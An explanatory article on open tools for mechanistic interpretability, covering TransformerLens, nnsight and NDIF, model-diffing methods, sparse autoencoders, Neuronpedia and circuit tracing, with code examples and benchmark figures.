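# Open tools for interpretability research: TransformerLens and its successors

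## What did Neel Nanda's 2022 list ask toolmakers to build?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its answers. Engineers choose a network's architecture, but training sets its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. Nobody writes down what those numbers mean, so researchers try to work it out afterwards. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* likens this to turning a compiled program back into source code. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) hope for more assurance about how AI systems will behave and for scientific answers about the nature of intelligence, but they expect many of the benefits to come only after the methods improve.

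Most of the work concerns transformers, the networks behind language models. One such model, GPT-2 Small from 2019, usually predicts the next word correctly in sentences like "John and Mary had lunch, and John passed the salt to", where the answer is "Mary".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, in this model a list of 768 numbers. That vector is the start of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. An *activation* is any number or vector that the network computes internally. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with two parts. One part consists of 12 *attention heads*, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones. Without them, nothing at the position of "to" would reflect the names earlier in the sentence. The other part, the MLP,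 contains 3,072 *neurons*, single units that process the information at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at "to" into *logits*, one score for each of the roughly 50,000 possible next tokens, and turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers often measure the difference between two logits, here "Mary" minus "John", because the subtraction cancels anything that raises both equally, such as evidence that the next word is a name.

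A *circuit* is a set of connected model parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab, traced the circuit for sentences like this one and found 26 attention heads in it. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before. Others carry that information to the last position, where it stops a final group of heads, the name movers, from copying "John", so they copy "Mary" instead. Some of the heads that detect the repeat are *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head looks back to B when A recurs. At the second "John", it looks back to "and", the word after the first "John". "And" is a poor guess for the next word here, but finding a match is a sign that the name is a repeat.

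Two kinds of experiment support accounts like this. *Ablation* means removing a part's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what depends on it. In *activation patching*, the researcher runs a second prompt in which Mary passes the salt, so that the right answer becomes "John", and replaces one activation with its value from the original run. If the answer swings towards "Mary", that activation carried information about who was passing the salt. Ablation can make a part look less important than it was. When researchers ablate one of the main name movers in GPT-2 Small, for example, backup heads in later layers take over its function.

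Experiments like these need software that can pause a model partway through, read or change a value, and carry on. GPT-2 Small alone has 144 heads and almost 37,000 neurons, so the software also has to make it easy to run thousands of experiments.

### The case for shared tools

Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a sequence of online posts from the turn of 2022 and 2023. The newsletter ML & AI Safety Updates (2023) recommended it in the first week of January. Nanda wrote it mainly for newcomers to the field looking for a place to start, and graded the problems by difficulty from A to D. Problems graded A are good for beginners and might take a few days to two weeks after some preparation. Those graded B are still accessible to beginners but take at least several weeks. Those graded C are harder or vaguer and might take a two-to-three-month internship,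 while those graded D are ambitious ideas that Nanda had only sketched. An asterisk marks the problems Nanda found most exciting. Nanda called the grades, and especially the time estimates, rough guesses.

The post "Techniques, Tooling and Automation" contains problems 6.1 to 6.59, many of which ask people to find out where existing techniques break. Nanda argued for building tools because the field was so young that each paper used somewhat different, improvised methods, and because the work was slow. Nanda wanted researchers eventually to understand models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and saw no way to do that without saving researchers' time. If common operations take a few lines of code and run quickly, researchers have more time for research. Nanda had written a library, TransformerLens, for reading and changing the internals of GPT-style models, and cited how much it sped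 up Nanda's own work as evidence that tools help. Nanda added that the big labs often had excellent internal tools but rarely released them.

Nanda may be biased about the value of his own tool, but a team at the AI company Anthropic, where he had worked, had reported much the same thing a year earlier. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the system Anthropic built for this research. A researcher starts a server that loads a model across as many processors as it needs, then connects to it from a notebook. The researcher writes a short function, attaches it to one of the model's named "probe points" and runs some text through the model. The function receives the activation at that point and can save it or return a changed version for the rest of the computation to use, so zeroing a neuron takes a few lines of code.

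The function runs on the server, next to the model, which makes heavier jobs faster. To find the ten passages that activate each neuron most strongly, the server can run millions of passages through the model and keep only a running top ten. Sending every activation back to the researcher would be orders of magnitude slower. Garcon took about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing infrastructure, and the interpretability team came to use it for essentially all its work, even on models small enough to run without it. Elhage and colleagues said they were not offering the code to outsiders because it depended closely on Anthropic's own models and machines, but they invited other labs to get in touch and compare notes.

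Garcon inspired TransformerLens, which gave people outside the labs a similar tool. The post listed only a few other open tools. Alan Cooney's CircuitsVis let researchers put interactive pictures of a model's internals into their Python notebooks. Transformer-Utils came from a pseudonymous researcher, Nostalgebraist. Nanda's own website, Neuroscope, was still under construction and showed the text that most activates each neuron in several models. Nanda also pointed to two more general packages, Google's Learning Interpretability Tool and Captum, as possibly relevant.

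### The requests

The first large request was for a "wiki" of attention heads (6.26, graded B to C, with an asterisk). Researchers already had simple tests for some types of head. To find induction heads, for example, they feed the model a string of random tokens twice. Random text has no patterns to memorise, so the model can predict the second half only by copying from the first. The test measures how much attention each head pays to the token it should copy. Nanda had run the same code for this test on about 40 models. *Tooling and Automation*, an online table that restates the problems one by one, describes the wiki as a combination of such tests for heads that translate, heads that pick up a task from a few examples, heads that recall facts, and the heads in the John-and-Mary circuit. Each head in each model would get a score for each type. A first version could be a set of saved tables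 with one row per head.

In Problem 6.27, rated C, Nanda asked for the same thing for neurons, perhaps starting with those that respond to a particular three-token sequence. This is harder, partly because there are many more neurons and partly because the usual evidence about them is weak. A neuron's top activating examples show only the extreme end of its activation range, and at lower strengths it may respond to something else entirely. Nanda also asked for ways to strengthen this evidence, such as cutting a passage down to the shortest text that still activates the neuron, sampling passages from the middle of the range as well as the top, and checking the examples against the tokens whose logits the neuron raises. Problem 6.35 was to add any of these to Neuroscope. Volunteers had to email Nanda for the code, which was not yet clean enough to publish.

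Nanda also suggested testing whether GPT-3 could spot what a neuron's top examples have in common (problem 6.39, rated B) and having it write the matched pairs of prompts that activation patching needs (6.40). Nanda admitted to having no great ideas in this area and left problem 6.41, rated D, for readers to fill in.

The most detailed request was for tools that compare two models (6.49 to 6.58). If the models' internal structures differ, a tool can compare only their behaviour, for example by running both on a large amount of text and looking for the tokens where their predictions diverge most (6.50). Nanda left open whether to measure divergence in probabilities, log probabilities or logits. If the models share a structure, a tool can also compare their weights (6.55), their activations (6.56) and each head's direct contribution to the logits (6.57). It can also use patching to find which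 parts make one model perform better on a given text (6.58).

Nanda proposed testing model-comparison tools on a case with a known answer. Given a one-layer model and a two-layer model, a good tool should identify induction heads as the big difference. Only the two-layer model can have a working induction head, because an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came before.

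### Comparing models and checking circuits since then

Researchers now call this kind of comparison model diffing, and mostly use it to find out what fine-tuning, a further round of training on narrower material, has done to a model. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, come close to problem 6.50. They run the original and the fine-tuned model on ordinary web text, and at every position they compute, for each token *v* in the vocabulary,

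Δ(*v*) = logit of *v* in the fine-tuned model − logit of *v* in the original model.

They keep the tokens with the largest increases at each position, then count which tokens appear most often across the text. Nanda's version measured how well each model predicts the actual next token, while theirs compares the models on every possible next token and so detects small shifts that never appear in the output. In a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code, a variant that sorts the tokens into groups produced one group with "Cake" and "culinary" and another with "Script" and "Code". A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capitals, which came from the headings of the training documents. On a model with hidden biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. The method needs only logits, but it currently requires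 both models to divide text into the same tokens.

The code is in the open diffing-toolkit repository, which also contains an earlier method, Activation Difference Lens. That method averages the differences between two models' activations, much as problem 6.56 proposed. Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens with Diff Mining than with Activation Difference Lens at every setting they tried, including when they mixed the fine-tuning data with twice as much ordinary text.

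Other tools look inside the models with sparse autoencoders, which the 2022 list does not mention. (In July 2024, Nanda added a note calling the list fairly out of date and giving this omission as an example.) A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. A crosscoder learns one such dictionary for two models together, so researchers can look for items that matter to only one of them. Shallow Review's *Model diffing*, a catalogue of work in the area, lists an open-source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder, with Nanda among its contributors. Crosscoders can require a lot of computation. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different designs. Collecting the activations for one pair of models occupied three high-end H100 processors for about a day,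 and training each crosscoder took one H100 another day.

It is unclear whether the extra effort is worthwhile, because simpler comparisons, of the sort Nanda graded B, have so far remained competitive. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) redesigned the crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, where earlier versions struggled. On ten test models, their version beat other methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched methods that don't use them. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that having a language model describe the behavioural differences in words worked about as well as an approach based on sparse autoencoders.

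Nanda also regretted that no open tool existed for causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research that he thought was the best attempt yet at a general test of a proposed circuit. The researcher first specifies which parts of a model matter for a task and what information each part carries. They then replace activations with ones from other inputs that, if the account is right, should make no difference. If the model's performance collapses, the account is wrong or incomplete. Redwood has since published its code in a library called rust_circuit. Researchers can also program the replacements themselves in any library that lets them change activations.

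### Nanda's warning

Nanda cautioned newcomers against rushing into automation, having noticed that many of them dismissed slow manual methods and went straight for whatever would obviously scale. An automated method can produce plausible results about a model that nobody understands well enough to check them. At the time, the field had only about three well-understood circuits in real language models. Nanda suggested it might be better to have at least 20 varied ones before concentrating on automation, because researchers can test a new technique on a circuit they already understand and see whether it gets the right answer. The number was a guess, and Nanda still called automation a vital goal. Nanda also warned that it is easy to spend months building infrastructure to run something at scale before noticing a basic flaw in the idea, and advised starting from one concrete example and trying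 to find out quickly whether the idea fails.

This applies more to some of the requests than to others. Researchers who use a library for quick patching still make their own judgements, but a catalogue that labels every head contains some of those judgements already, and its labels can be no better than the tests behind them. For example, the backup heads in GPT-2 Small contribute only weakly to the John-and-Mary task until someone ablates the head they stand in for, so a catalogue that scored heads only on ordinary runs would list them as minor.

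## How do TransformerLens and nnsight let researchers read and change a model's internals?

TransformerLens and nnsight are Python libraries that let a researcher run their own code during a model's computation. Until 2026, TransformerLens rebuilt every model in one common form so that the same experiment would work on all of them. nnsight leaves the model as it is and records the experiment separately, so the researcher can send the experiment to a bigger computer.

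### Reading and changing an activation

Nanda's introduction to the library, TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, works with GPT-2 Small. A researcher first loads the model, then runs some text through it while storing the activations:

```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
pattern = cache["pattern", 0]
```

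The cache stores activations, which the researcher can look up by name. Here "pattern" and 0 select the attention patterns in the first layer. Each of the layer's 12 heads has its own pattern, a grid of numbers showing how much each token attends to itself and to every earlier token. Storing every activation can take too much memory with a large model or a long text, so the researcher can also name the activations to keep and stop the run once the model has computed them.

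To change an activation, the researcher writes a *hook*, a function that returns a new value for the activation at a chosen point. This hook ablates head 8 in layer 0 (the numbering starts from 0):

```python
def remove_head(value, hook):
    value[:, :, 8, :] = 0
    return value

model.run_with_hooks(text,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.0.attn.hook_v", remove_head)])
```

The activation at `hook_v` holds the vectors that each head can copy from one position to another, so setting head 8's vectors to zero leaves it nothing to copy. This raised the model's loss on the notebook's example sentence from 4.00 to 5.45. The loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next, so an increase of 1.45 means the model assigned those tokens, on a geometric average, less than a quarter of their previous probability.

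Most of these models run in PyTorch, whose own hooks act on the inputs and outputs of whole layers. TransformerLens puts a named hook point around each activation, including those inside an attention layer. Nanda took this idea from Anthropic's Garcon. `run_with_hooks` removes the hook when the run finishes, but if the researcher's function crashes partway, the hook can stay attached and distort later runs until the researcher resets the model.

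### A patching experiment

Activation patching needs only a slightly longer hook. The notebook's clean prompt begins "After John and Mary went to the store" and continues with Mary giving someone a bottle of milk, so the next word should be "John". In the corrupted prompt John gives the milk, so the answer is "Mary". The measure is again a logit difference, now "John" minus "Mary". GPT-2 Small gets 4.28 on the clean prompt and −2.74 on the corrupted one, so it answers both correctly.

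During the corrupted run, the hook replaces the residual stream at one token position, at the start of one layer, with its cached value from the clean run. The score is the share of the gap that the replacement closes:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 1.5 after patching. The score is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, so patching this one activation restored three quarters of the difference. A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Scores can go above 1 if a patch pushes the logit difference past its clean value, or below 0 if it pushes it in the wrong direction.

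The notebook repeats this at all 17 token positions in each of the 12 layers, for 204 runs in total. At positions before the second mention of a name, the score must be 0, because attention only uses the current and earlier positions, and the two runs are identical up to that point. Patching the second mention at the very start of the model must give 1, because it turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. After that, the second mention remains the position that matters until heads in layers 7 and 8 move the information to the last token, where the model uses it to choose a name. This matches the circuit that Redwood Research traced. Patching the residual stream shows only where the information is, so the researcher has to patch heads one at a time to find out which ones moved it.

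### One common form for every model

The original TransformerLens had its own implementation of the transformer and loaded each model's published weights into it. GPT-2's original code, for example, stores the attention weights for all its heads in large combined matrices. TransformerLens gives the heads their own axis, so that a researcher can select head 8 by its number, without changing the computation. Since every model has the same layout, the notebook can use the same code to rerun its search for induction heads on DistilGPT-2, a smaller relative of GPT-2.

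TransformerLens also simplified the weights as it loaded them. Most of the simplification has to do with layer normalisation, a step GPT-2 applies whenever a layer reads from the residual stream. It takes the vector at one position, subtracts the mean of its 768 entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. Call the result *x̂*. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. If *w* and *b* are those weights and biases, and the next layer multiplies by a matrix *W* and adds a bias *B*, then

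(*x̂* ⊙ *w* + *b*)*W* + *B* = *x̂*(diag(*w*)*W*) + (*bW* + *B*)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry and diag(*w*) is a matrix with *w* along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. TransformerLens stores diag(*w*)*W* as the next layer's weights and *bW* + *B* as its bias, and no longer needs *w* or *b*. If the normalisation would double an entry and the next layer would triple it, the new weight is simply 6. The two sides of the equation are equal for every input, so this "folding" leaves the predictions unchanged. It makes analysis easier because a researcher who wants to know what a neuron responds to can read one set of weights instead of combining two. The division by the standard deviation has to stay, because it isn't linear, but it has its own hook point.

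Folding can also reveal hidden structure. GPT-2 has no bias on its output logits, but folding the final normalisation creates one, and this bias tracks how common each token is. It adds about 7 to the logits of the comma and "the", and subtracts almost 4 from those of rare tokens such as "RandomRedditor". It also favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1.3, enough to make "John" 3.7 times as likely, all else being equal. A researcher who looked only at the logit difference of 4.28 on the clean prompt would attribute some of this general preference for "John" to the circuit. The patching score avoids this problem because all three of its logit differences include the same 1.3, which cancels when they are subtracted.

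The other default steps remove quantities that cannot affect the predictions. Because layer normalisation subtracts the mean, no layer uses the mean of the residual stream. TransformerLens therefore centres the weights that write to the stream, so that everything they add has a mean of zero. Otherwise, the unused mean could affect a researcher's comparison of two vectors.

Centring the output weights relies on the formula that turns logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant *c* to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^*c*, which cancels:

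e^(*z*ᵢ + *c*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ + *c*) = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

TransformerLens can therefore subtract the average across the vocabulary. This changes the logits without changing the probabilities, and a head that raises every logit equally no longer appears to support a particular word. TransformerLens also combines the heads' constant terms into one bias for the whole attention layer. Each head's attention weights add up to 1, so these terms contribute the same amount whatever the head attends to.

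These arguments depend on the architecture. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which rescales the vector without subtracting its mean, so the mean of the residual stream matters. TransformerLens' reference page, *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, tells users to turn off bias folding and the accompanying centring for such models.

### The rebuild in version 3.0

The common form took a lot of work to maintain. Most open models come with working code in the Transformers library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. To support a new architecture, a TransformerLens contributor had to rewrite that code in the library's own form, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could be a bug. Such a bug could lead an interpretability researcher to explain a computation that the real model does not perform.

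In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer, who maintained the library at the time, reported that many people were unsure how to add a model and that matching Hugging Face's logits was a problem. One proposal was a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, but Meyer thought it very likely that none of the ideas being discussed would be the eventual solution.

*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new wrapper design, TransformerBridge, on 17 April 2026. It runs the original Hugging Face model and uses an *adapter* to map that model's parts onto a standard set of components, such as embeddings, attention and MLPs, with the same hook points on each. Contributors now write one adapter per architecture instead of a new implementation, and tests compare the wrapped model's outputs with those of the original. Version 3.0 supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models at launch, up from roughly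 two dozen model families in version 2.0. However, Larson described the versions for Mamba, which is not a transformer, as rough proofs of concept, and the new loader did not yet have the old option of spreading a model over several processors.

The library no longer folds or centres the weights by default, which is the change most likely to surprise existing users. A model loaded the new way makes the same predictions as before, but some of its internal values differ. The same notebook could therefore give different results when measuring, for example, how much each head adds to a logit. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, these users should call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading to restore the old processing. The old activation names still work alongside the new ones.

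### nnsight and the intervention graph

nnsight worked with original models from the start. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, illustrate it with an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Given "The truth is the", the researcher sets three neurons in layer 16 to the value 10 at the last position:

```python
down = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
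with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    down.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    out = model.output.save()
```

This reverses the meaning of the output, so the model produces, for example, "lie" instead of "truth". In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, nnsight first records the indented lines as an *intervention graph*, a description of the experiment that it can run later on this computer or another one. `save()` marks a result that the researcher wants back.

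A neural network's computation is a graph in which values feed into operations that produce new values. The researcher's edit is a second, smaller graph, and two kinds of connection join it to the first. A *getter* passes a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations, and a *setter* passes a value the researcher has computed to one of the model's operations. In the example, a getter takes the activations of the layer's neurons, an operation changes three of them to 10, and a setter passes the result to the model's next matrix multiplication.

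The combined graph must not contain a cycle. For example, a setter in layer 5 cannot use a value from a getter in layer 10 of the same run, because layer 10's value depends on layer 5. To put a layer 10 activation into layer 5, a researcher has to save it from one run and insert it in another.

Adding `remote=True` sends the graph to NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that keeps large models loaded. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that the service uses Delta, a supercomputing system at the University of Illinois, and is free to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator. Many people share the same copy of a model on NDIF, for jobs that may last only a fraction of a second, whereas on an ordinary cluster each researcher reserves machines and loads their own copy.

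The graph format makes sharing a model safer. Garcon ran whatever code a researcher gave it, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. An intervention graph describes operations on the model's values. The server adds them to a single run without permanently altering the model, so one person's ablation doesn't affect anyone else's experiment. Researchers who need the model's parameters work with a copy of them.

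nnsight has since changed how it runs experiments. According to NNsight's guide for AI coding agents, current versions take the researcher's block of code and run it directly in a separate thread. When the code asks for a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model gets there. Ordinary Python such as `if` statements therefore works on real values, but the researcher has to request activations in the order the model computes them. Code that asks for layer 5 and then layer 2 fails, because layer 2 has already finished. The original safety argument depended on the server receiving a graph and not arbitrary code, so it doesn't automatically carry over to this design.

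### What the benchmarks compare

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed several libraries on a computer with four H100 processors. The patching test used a batch of 32 sentences of the John-and-Mary kind. "Setup" is the time to load the model into memory, and all times are in seconds.

| Model | Setup, TransformerLens | Setup, nnsight | Patching, TransformerLens | Patching, nnsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
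| GPT2-XL | 9.0 | 3.5 | 0.205 | 0.073 |
| Gemma-7B | 21.6 | 6.4 | 0.208 | 0.227 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 6.0 | 0.332 | 0.335 |

On the two larger models, patching took about the same time with either library. Setup took longer with TransformerLens, probably because it was converting the weights to its common form. Setup happens once per session, so the extra time matters little to someone who then runs hundreds of patches. The measurements also predate TransformerBridge, which leaves the weights in their original form.

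A separate test compared running nnsight on the researchers' own cluster with sending the same work to NDIF, using the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Larger models took longer to load on the cluster, while NDIF already had the models loaded. Communicating with NDIF added a roughly constant delay to each patching job. NDIF was faster for models of about 3 billion parameters or more, though the threshold for other users will depend on their hardware and connection.

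### Uniform names and faster engines

One drawback of working directly on Hugging Face models is that each architecture names its parts differently. The list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama, so code written for one fails on the other. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) adds a thin layer on top of nnsight that gives the parts uniform names in more than 50 model variants, so a researcher can write `layers_output[5]` for any of them. Five months later, TransformerLens 3.0 adopted much the same approach, putting standard names over Hugging Face's own code.

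nnterp also tests each model when it loads. It checks that activations have the expected shapes, that each token's attention adds up to 1, and that changing an activation changes the output. Version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library showed why this is useful. Layers in Llama and Qwen models had previously returned their activations inside a tuple, a kind of Python list, and researchers' code took the first item. After the update the layers returned the activations directly, so "the first item" was now the activations for the first prompt in the batch. Many experiments carried on without an error message and used the wrong data. nnterp's tests caught the change on the first day. Dumas describes them as sanity checks that can still miss subtle bugs, especially in the code for reading attention patterns, which depends on the names of variables inside Hugging Face's library.

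Speed becomes a bigger problem when a model writes long answers, because it runs once for every new token. Companies that serve models to many users rely on software such as vLLM, which groups requests efficiently, but standard vLLM gives little access to activations. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds ways to read and change the residual stream. Its developers timed how long it took to collect activations from one layer while OPT-30B wrote 1,000 answers. The plugin was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's library, 10.6 times as fast as the version of nnsight that then ran on vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. However, they had tuned the plugin on the test cluster, and a newer nnsight matched its speed in an early trial on one processor. The result doesn't conflict with the earlier benchmark, which timed patching on a fixed batch of prompts,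 not the writing of long answers.

Lin released a broader tool, interp-engine, on 31 August 2026 (*Introducing*, 2026). It also builds on vLLM, but has 34 standard hook points, which keep the same names across models from GPT-2 to Google's Gemma 4. Lin wrote it to run Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals. On the large open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library. In a demonstration on the same model, interp-engine ran one of Neuronpedia's analysis tools about 7 times as fast as that library and gave the same output. Neither figure compares it with TransformerLens or nnsight. Lin also compared interp-engine's outputs on more than 50 models with those of Hugging Face's library and other interpretability tools, and found several cases where the other tools were wrong.

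## Where can researchers look up what a neuron, attention head or feature does?

With TransformerLens or nnsight, a researcher can measure a neuron's activation on a given text, but finding out what the neuron responds to requires looking at its activations on a lot of text. Some open tools visualize activations, and some websites store the results for others to look up. The largest of these sites, Neuronpedia, had data on more than 40 models by November 2026. Its pages are good places to start an investigation, but they are weaker evidence of what a component does than they appear to be.

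### CircuitsVis and Neuroscope

CircuitsVis turns a head's cached attention pattern into an interactive picture in a researcher's notebook. Hovering over a token shows how much the head attends from that token to each earlier one. Another function colours each token by any number the researcher chooses, such as a neuron's activation. The code dates from November 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *CircuitsVis*. The TransformerLens demo notebook installs CircuitsVis in place of PySvelte, an older, unmaintained library.

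Neuroscope, Nanda's website, has a page for each neuron in several models. Whereas CircuitsVis shows whatever text the researcher gives it, each Neuroscope page shows the 20 passages on which the neuron responded most strongly. For example, one neuron in a one-layer model responds to "the" after "love", apparently in the comments on craft blogs. As with Garcon, a program runs a large body of text through the model and keeps only the top passages. This takes a lot of computation but happens only once, and afterwards anyone with a browser can read the page.

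The page's contents depend on which text was run through the model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, an older language model from Google. Its "neurons" were the 768 entries of the vector BERT produces for a whole sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about what particular songs mean. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each dataset suggested a clear but unrelated explanation of the neuron. Across four datasets, the neurons studied had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

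Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked at random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of the 768 entries. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the sets of sentences drawn at random. A consistent pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of the model. The explanation seems to be that BERT places sentences on similar topics close together, and each dataset in its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours, so they resemble each other. Taking examples from the model's training text helps only partly.

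### From neurons to features

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) give in *circuit-tracer*, is that a model needs to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which look for a larger set of directions that each stand for one concept. In its simplest form, an SAE takes an activation vector *h* and computes

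*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)  (the encoder)

*ĥ* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d  (the decoder)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *z* is the strength of one feature, and each column of *W*_d is that feature's direction. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their strengths, to approximate *h*. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ|

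The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so the SAE has to reconstruct each activation from only a few of them. A larger λ makes *z* sparser and the reconstruction worse.

In early 2024 Joseph Bloom released SAEs for GPT-2 Small. According to *GPT2 Small SAEs*, they expand the residual stream's 768 dimensions 32-fold, to 24,576 features, and were trained on 300 million tokens. Later designs enforce sparsity differently. Some keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Those in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma 2 models, set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

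Researchers can train SAEs of many designs and load published ones with SAELens, an open library from Neuronpedia's parent organisation, Decode Research. Evaluating SAEs is harder, because nobody has a list of a real model's true features. In April 2026 SAELens added a benchmark of artificial activations built from about 16,000 known features (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Researchers can check whether an SAE recovers those features, although success on artificial data may not carry over to a real model.

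Some evidence suggests that the features depend on the method used to find them. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, find directions without training an SAE. They search for directions along which the distribution of activations is least like a bell curve, such as one that responds only to certain words and so is near zero most of the time and occasionally large. They then compared each direction with its closest SAE feature. Some pairs matched well, but many matched only moderately or weakly.

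Training an SAE doesn't name its features either. To name them, someone still has to look at the top activating examples, and the dataset can mislead them just as it can with neurons.

### Neuronpedia and automatic explanations

Nobody can label millions of features by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 is given passages with the neuron's activation marked on each token, and writes a short explanation. A model then uses only that explanation to predict the activation at each token of some text. The explanation's score is usually the correlation between the predicted and real activations. If the explanation is "words about weather" but the neuron also responds to "train", the predictions will miss the activations on "train" and the score will fall.

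OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, but acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that humans wrote better ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied a stricter test, checking whether each neuron activates on all the inputs that fit its explanation and only on those. Even the explanations with the most confident scores had high error rates. The neurons also had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts named in their explanations.

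Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia that summer as a reference for GPT-2 Small's neurons, using OpenAI's data and code and data from Neuroscope. It soon became a game in which players explained neurons, with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. The scores came from a language model and measure how well an explanation helps a model predict a neuron's activations, which isn't quite the same as whether the explanation is correct.

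Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one research question, and rebuilt the site around SAE features. When he released the code as free software in March 2025, the site had 11 models, more than 60 million features and similar items, and more than 50 million explanations. Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind's collection for ten Gemma 3 models, has since added over 64 million more, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). A feature's page shows its top activating examples, how often it activates and the tokens whose logits it raises most. For many models, visitors can also try their own text or steer the model by strengthening a feature while it generates text.

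The explanations have improved in ways that Nanda asked for in 2022. One of Neuronpedia's current methods, *np_max-act-logits*, gives the explaining model 24 tokens around each activation peak and the ten tokens whose logits the feature raises most, so the explanation can draw on the feature's effect on output as well as the input that activates it. A method that works well for one model can fail on another. When Lin and colleagues labelled the neurons of a small OpenAI model trained only on Python, the usual explainers gave labels like "snippets of code", while a new explainer written for Python gave labels like "for loop and its iterable".

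Most methods also produce only one explanation per neuron, which works poorly for polysemantic neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups a neuron's activations by meaning, explains each group separately and revises the explanations by comparing them with the real activations.

### Tracing a circuit through features

The open library circuit-tracer, released in May 2025, helps researchers see how features work together, which looking them up one at a time doesn't show. Two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme developed it, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia hosts a version that requires no code.

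The library uses *transcoders*, relatives of SAEs that take the input of an MLP and predict its output, so that their features can stand in for the MLP's neurons. Given a prompt such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it picks the likeliest next tokens and works backwards from them. To make this tractable, it holds the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation steps at their values for this prompt. The input to any feature *t* is then a plain sum:

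input to *t* = constant + Σₛ *A*(*s* → *t*)

Here *s* runs over the prompt's tokens, the earlier features and "error nodes", which hold what the transcoders did not reconstruct. *A*(*s* → *t*) is the direct effect of *s* on *t*. Suppose the prompt is a request for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature that promotes "Austin" has an input of 5. That input might be the sum of 3 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a "capital" feature and 0.5 from error nodes.

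All the direct effects together make up an *attribution graph*. The full graph is too dense to read, so the library removes the nodes and connections that matter least. The researcher reads the examples for the remaining features, groups similar features and labels the groups. They can then test their interpretation by changing a feature's value and running the model again.

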